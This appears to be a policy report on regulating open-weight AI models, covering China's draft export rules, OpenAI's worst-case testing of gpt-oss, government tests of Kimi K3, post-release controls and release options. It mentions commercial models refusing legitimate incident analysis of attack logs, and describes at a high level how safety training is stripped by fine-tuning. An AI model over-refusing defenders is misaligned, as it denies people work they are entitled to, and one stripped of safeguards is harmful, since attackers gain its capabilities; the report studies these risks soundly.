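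None of the listed cases mentions open publication. But the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may well mean open releases, and companies seem to be treating it that way. On 22 October the state broadcaster's commentary account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing (etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026)). If that is right, registration took six days at most, which would not delay a release much but is too short for serious tests of hacking or biology.

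Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If the licensing rules take effect, the commerce and science ministries will review applications, and existing regulations give them 30 working days for an initial decision. They could count a model's parameters in an afternoon, but to judge whether it met the malicious-code threshold, they would need testers like AISI's or would have to trust the developer.

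### Control at home and copies abroad

The Chinese government has unusually strong power over the country's AI developers. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. A company that needs the state's permission to run its chatbot, raise foreign money or sell itself has good reason to listen when an official suggests waiting a few weeks before publishing a model.

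Some companies became more cautious in the autumn. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. The draft may partly explain this caution, but Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship closed, and its managers had argued in January for more revenue from paid access. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the weights in August, two months before the draft appeared.

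The Chinese government can also limit what people do with open models inside China. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that officials are probably right to feel secure, because anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience must pass several identity checks and post on monitored platforms. These controls help against political campaigns but do much less against hackers, who don't need an audience.

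Outside China, the Chinese government has no more control over published weights than the US government or the EU does. Cheung and Wang note that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face alone. Rakuten built what was then Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore built its national model on Qwen. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. If the Commerce Ministry regretted one of these releases, it could only punish the developer and block the next model.

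The Chinese government has reasons to keep approving releases. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, and open models let developers elsewhere contribute improvements. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to weights that anyone can inspect. To weigh those benefits against a possible danger, a ministry would need good evidence of the danger, which registration doesn't provide.

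The draft may speed up some of the releases it is meant to control. ChinaTalk points out that the rules would not cover weights that are already public, so a developer with a model above the thresholds has a reason to publish it before the catalogue becomes final.

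## Open-weight releases: what can be checked before and controlled after

Under both the American testing framework and China's draft export rules, a developer could publish a powerful open-weight model before any official has measured what it can do. Officials then depend on the developer's tests, or on whatever testing their own staff can finish in the days before the weights are released. OpenAI ran unusually demanding tests before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the American and British institutes had a week to produce a short assessment.

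### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

According to Commey, the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. Anyone who can run a model this small can also try to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI would have learned little about what an attacker could do from testing the released version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers made hostile versions of the larger model and tested those.

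They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without weakening its other abilities. They also trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was nowhere near the level of concern. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with good training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

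OpenAI tested whether a hostile version of gpt-oss would reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the hostile model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On hacking tests, which used competition puzzles and five simulated networks, it again did worse than o3 overall.

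The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download. The hostile version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest at biology, often by a small margin. But the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models hadn't been given the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. When gpt-oss didn't have that training either, another published model scored about as well on most of the tests.

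Outside groups had a limited role in the assessment. SecureBio, a nonprofit, worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests, in which the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above DeepSeek-R1. METR (2025) reviewed the method for both biology and cybersecurity but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI describes such reviews as an additional perspective on its evidence about risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's own safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach the High capability threshold in either field.

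A regulator would find this kind of evidence very useful before an open release because it concerns the model an attacker would build. But the conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier rating of o3. The two models performed about equally in SecureBio's biology tests, so if OpenAI had rated o3 too low, it probably made the same mistake with gpt-oss. The researchers also tested a near-final version of the model rather than the exact file OpenAI published. They considered the versions similar, but a regulator would want to confirm this.

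### What governments learned about Kimi K3

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Four days earlier, CAISI and AISI had reported that K3 was the best open model at hacking but well behind the best American models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Those models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, more than twice K3's score. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. In April, AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

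Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights, so the institutes tested K3 as Moonshot hosted it and did not try to make it more dangerous through further training. According to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), AISI planned to run its standard set of 70 narrow hacking tests once the weights were public. Those results would come too late to affect the release.

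| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the weights | At launch, August 2025 | 11 days after launch, July 2026 |
| Outsiders involved before that | SecureBio and METR, with OpenAI's help | CAISI and AISI |
| Fields | Biology and hacking | Hacking |
| Hostile further training | Yes, by OpenAI | Not by the two institutes |
| Government best placed to require more | United States, but no law did | China, but no rule did |

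Britain and the United States had no legal power over the release, and the European AI Office gained its enforcement powers six days too late. Only the Chinese government could realistically have required more, but it checked public chatbots' answers and did not require exporters to register until October.

### Why the worst version counts

A downloaded copy of an open model may lack the safeguards that count in a closed model's favour. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced user could get it to do. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models.

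Testing an open-weight model against the best-equipped attacker makes sense even though most criminals have little money or skill. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download.

Closed models can have a similar weakness. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. Closed models therefore shouldn't be assumed safe, but OpenAI can screen the service's users or shut it down, while nobody can impose such controls on weights that someone has already downloaded.

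Testing the worst version of a model costs much more than giving the model a set of questions. Testers need the weights, people who can train large models, and a lot of computing power. OpenAI assumed its attacker would have at least $1 million to spend on computing. If CAISI spent that much on each model, its entire annual budget would cover ten models and leave nothing for salaries. Training a hostile version of K3 would probably cost more still, because K3 has about 23 times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model.

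An exemption for models no stronger than the best published one would be even more expensive. To compare a new model fairly with three published rivals, testers would have to give all four the same hostile training. At the same price per model, one decision would cost $4 million, or 40% of CAISI's budget.

The answer also depends on which attacker the testers imagine. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants testers to specify the attacker in advance, including their skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. OpenAI's test was fairly clear about its attacker, and a regulator could ask whether $1 million was enough. If a law doesn't specify an attacker, a developer can pass by assuming a weak one. Zhang also quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that current tests can show that a system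 is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Tse and colleagues think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one, though they don't suggest how much lower. They mean the ability of the model as released. An attacker may increase it with further training, and the developer won't be able to see or stop the misuse.

Suppose a law treated a closed model as dangerous if it finished AISI's simulated network attack in half of its attempts, and an open model if it finished in a quarter. K3 finished once in ten attempts. Wilson's method gives a 95% range of about 2% to 40% for its true success rate, so K3 falls below the threshold for closed models but could be above or below the one for open models. Officials would need more attempts to determine which, but they had only a few days.

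A lower line for open models also has a practical justification, because someone running one can keep trying without a provider noticing. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%. The chance would be lower against a real company, where failed attempts might set off alarms, but a closed model's provider might have cut the user off long before the twentieth attempt.

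If officials have already tested a hostile version of a model, its score includes the effect of further training. They shouldn't lower the line again for that training, because that would count the same danger twice. They should still leave a margin for better tools that appear later, and because nobody can withdraw the model after release. A regulator could reasonably let developers choose between an expensive worst-case test with a small safety margin and a cheap test with a large one.

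### When an open model is likely to catch up

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. In July, AISI estimated that the gap in hacking was four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark reports that GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that K3 was six months behind and thought the gap was at least four. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro is longer, at eight months, partly because it covers more than hacking.

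If a closed model crosses a fixed line on 1 December 2026, a lag of four months means that an open model will cross it around 1 April 2027. A lag of seven months moves the date to 1 July. Some of the work that governments might want to do in that time would fit, and some wouldn't:

| Task | Basis for the estimate | Finished if begun on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify one closed model | OpenAI took 25 days with GPT-6 Astra | 26 December 2026 |
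| Test a closed model under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | 31 December 2026 |
| Open a European case against a developer | About five months after the Hugging Face attack | May 2027 |
| Bring a signed law into force | About a year for New York's RAISE Act | December 2027 |
| Build a full American testing centre | At least 18 months, by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate | June 2028 or later |

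If a government already had testers and legal powers, it could examine the closed model and warn companies before an open one caught up. A law written after the closed model appeared would almost certainly come too late.

The time needed to repair software is harder to estimate. Commey points out that a patch protects people only after someone has checked it and users have installed it. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes reports of software flaws found with AI to the organisations that need to fix them. The announcement did not include repair times.

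The calculation also depends on how a law defines its line. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack. Moonshot published the weights of K3, which had also finished the attack once, 111 days later. The open model therefore caught up in less than four months if the line was one success in ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, enough to cross a line set at half, but K3's single success is not good evidence that K3 would cross it too.

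All these lags are measured from one public release to another. A developer usually has a model for some time before releasing it, so access to closed models before their release gives a government more warning about open ones. This makes early testing worth funding even if the government can't test the open models before they are released.

An attacker may also need time and money after the weights are released. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running K3. That is more than three times the 18 that would hold a compressed copy in memory. But AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At these advertised prices, which may differ from the real cost, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

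### Who can act once the weights are public

After publication, officials can still put pressure on companies that store the weights, run the model, use it in their products or sell the chips:

| Who | What a government could ask for | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove the files or check who downloads them | Earlier downloads, foreign copies and renamed versions |
| Cloud providers | Stop offering the model and check customers' identities | Private servers, foreign clouds and customers who load the model themselves |
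| Business users | Stop using the model or add safeguards | Criminals and private individuals |
| Chip suppliers | Refuse or report certain sales | Smuggled chips, chips already sold and models small enough for ordinary computers |

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope are the obvious place to start controlling released weights, because most people look for models there. Tse and colleagues note that altered versions on these sites often lose the original model's restrictions on use. A site could search for exact copies of a file fairly easily, but it would have to examine many modified copies to identify them. A U.S. order to remove weights would also raise the same free-speech objections as requiring a license to publish them.

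A cloud provider that sells access to K3 knows it is running the model, but one that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer has loaded. Moonshot has some influence over the first kind of provider through its licence, which TechInformed reports requires certain businesses offering K3 as a service to make a separate agreement with the company. The Chinese government could press Moonshot to refuse these agreements, and law-abiding providers that need one would then have to stop selling access. The requirement doesn't apply to a company that runs K3 only for its own staff, and a criminal would ignore it. It may also disqualify Moonshot from the European open-source exemption.

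Ordinary law gives governments the most power over business users. They can keep a model out of public contracts, and European regulators can act against a company whose product breaks the rules. *The Open Weight Paradox* adds that, under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that deploy modified models can be liable for the harm those models cause. These rules give a hospital or bank good reason to check an open model before using it, but they don't help against an anonymous attacker.

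Running K3 at full speed takes 64 specialised chips, and few people can buy that many without a supplier noticing, so chip controls give officials some chance of finding a group that wants to do it. Officials have almost no chance of finding someone who runs the smaller gpt-oss model, because a good home computer can have the 16 gigabytes of memory it needs. If developers can fit a dangerous ability into a model of that size, chip controls will no longer work against it.

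### Would a ban work?

The release of K3, a strong Chinese model that anyone could download, led to new calls for restrictions. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* observes that K3's low price, open weights and lack of guardrails delighted technologists and alarmed national security officials.

Supporters of a ban can argue that it would help even if it didn't stop everybody. A ban that removed K3 from the main hosting sites and clouds would keep it away from most businesses and many casual users. Tse and colleagues think the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying these models takes skill and expensive equipment. Even a partial barrier could therefore keep many petty criminals from using them, at least until someone made a smaller version.

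Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* calls enforcing a ban "futile" and recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model without guardrails. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes further, arguing that a ban without a supervised alternative moves people to where officials can see less of what they do. They may use foreign providers, run models privately or buy smuggled chips. By December 2025, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips.

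The evidence for this displacement is mixed. The smuggling case shows that some people get around controls and that investigators catch some of them, but not how many others gave up. *The Open Weight Paradox* also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders had evidence or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. Those tools were public services that an employee can open in a browser, which is much easier to hide than 64 chips.

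The harm to defenders from restricting open models is better documented. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. According to Commey, the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A ban on open models would have removed that option, although closed providers could offer emergency access to verified defenders.

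The effect of a ban on publishing weights depends largely on whether it applies before or after publication. The US government could probably stop an American company from publishing weights if Congress gave it the power and the courts allowed it, but it couldn't stop a foreign company such as Moonshot. A ban on gpt-oss would have achieved very little because published models were already about as capable. If an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of every other open one, a ban might delay open access to that level of capability by months, until a foreign developer matched it. The delay could help defenders a lot if they had a plan for using the time.

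Two federal bills bear on this choice, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, but neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. A shutdown law does little about published weights if, like California's vetoed SB 1047, it covers only copies under the developer's control. A law promoting American open models would not ensure that they are tested before release unless it made someone responsible for testing them.

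### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers should open a model only as far as they can demonstrate that doing so is safe. They point out that one company may currently decide a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing.

Tse and colleagues divide models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, because even a hostile version would pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, for example to approved researchers. The developer holds back a red model. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 roughly followed the yellow route. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai gave more people access through its service, and finally it released the weights.

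Tiers could give officials time to learn, if each stage lasts long enough and the developer is willing to stop. K3 also had a hosted stage before its weights were released, but Moonshot had announced the release date in advance, and eleven days left little time to change plans after a bad result. A regulator using tiers would have to measure what a maliciously modified version can do and how well the safeguards survive further training. Tse and colleagues warn that current tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

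They also suggest basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models ahead of these would get the fullest tests and an outside audit, those level with them standard tests, and those well behind only simple ones. This would suit a small office, because CAISI and AISI already make that comparison. But a model that is "well behind" may trail by only a few months, and several small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks harmless.

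### Safe harbours tied to independent tests

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, has proposed safe harbours tied to independent tests. A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. The proposal would give developers a reason to pay for good tests before publishing a model, and the government wouldn't need to run every test itself.

The value of the protection would depend on its conditions. If a developer could earn it by testing only the model as released, gpt-oss would have qualified without anyone making a version modified for harmful use. The regulator would need to specify what kind of attacker to assume, which fields to cover and what result counts as a pass. It would also need staff who could repeat some of the tests, for the same reason that Illinois will need people who can question an auditor's report.

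METR's part in the gpt-oss release illustrates why lawmakers would have to choose between requiring an outside group to review a developer's method and requiring it to repeat the training. A review costs much less, but a review alone can't show whether someone else would have got more capability out of the model. Lawmakers could reasonably compromise by requiring a review for every model and a full repeat for those close to the line.

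Officials would also have to confirm that the published file is the one the testers examined. This is easy, because software can calculate a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The protection should cover only that file, since a later version could behave differently.

### A fixed delay behind the frontier

Another option is to allow an open release once closed models of the same ability have been available for a set time, such as six months. Defenders could use the closed models to find and repair flaws before everyone had access to the same ability.

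If such a rule had applied to GLM-5.2, Z.ai would have had to wait about seven more weeks to release it, because it performed like a closed model that was 4.3 months old. A model seven months behind could have been released immediately. The rule would therefore delay only developers that closely trail the best closed models, and those outside the country that adopted it could ignore it.

The regulator would have to decide which closed model an open one matches. AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro somewhere between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models came out about three months apart, so officials applying a six-month rule would have had two possible dates. They would also need separate comparisons for hacking and biology.

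Commey's economic model offers a way to estimate whether a delay is long enough. Suppose defenders get a model immediately and the public gets it after τ years. The defenders succeed if they put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find an equally good substitute. The chance of this is:

p = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish their work, and λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute. In Commey's example, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers take nearly 13. With a six-month delay, the chance of success is about 60%.

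Attackers might need only four months on average if they wait for the next foreign open model. In that case, λ is 3 and the chance falls to 43%. Even delaying the release forever would raise it only to 45%, because attackers would usually find a substitute first. Helping defenders work faster would then be more useful than delaying the release further.

### Weighing who gains from withholding

Commey also compares four policies: keeping a model closed, giving defenders a head start, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost no safeguards. Withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders if the attackers can find substitutes sooner. A government that withholds a model might therefore delay a small hospital's security team more than a foreign intelligence service. But publishing also helps petty criminals who couldn't have found a substitute,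 and nobody can reverse a release.

Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations, not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for keeping the model closed rose to 32%, almost equal to the share for publishing with safeguards.

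An exemption based on this approach would use the right test, but no regulator could apply it today. Officials would need to know how soon attackers and defenders could each get a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many new criminals an open release would create. They would also need to know how much extra security work wider access produces and how often closed models refuse legitimate defenders. Commey finds that nobody has measured any of these properly.

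Officials could start collecting some of the figures without a new capability test. Gold Eagle could record the time between finding a flaw and installing a repair, and developers of closed models could report how often they block verified security teams. The number of new attackers would be much harder to estimate, because most would have no reason to reveal themselves.
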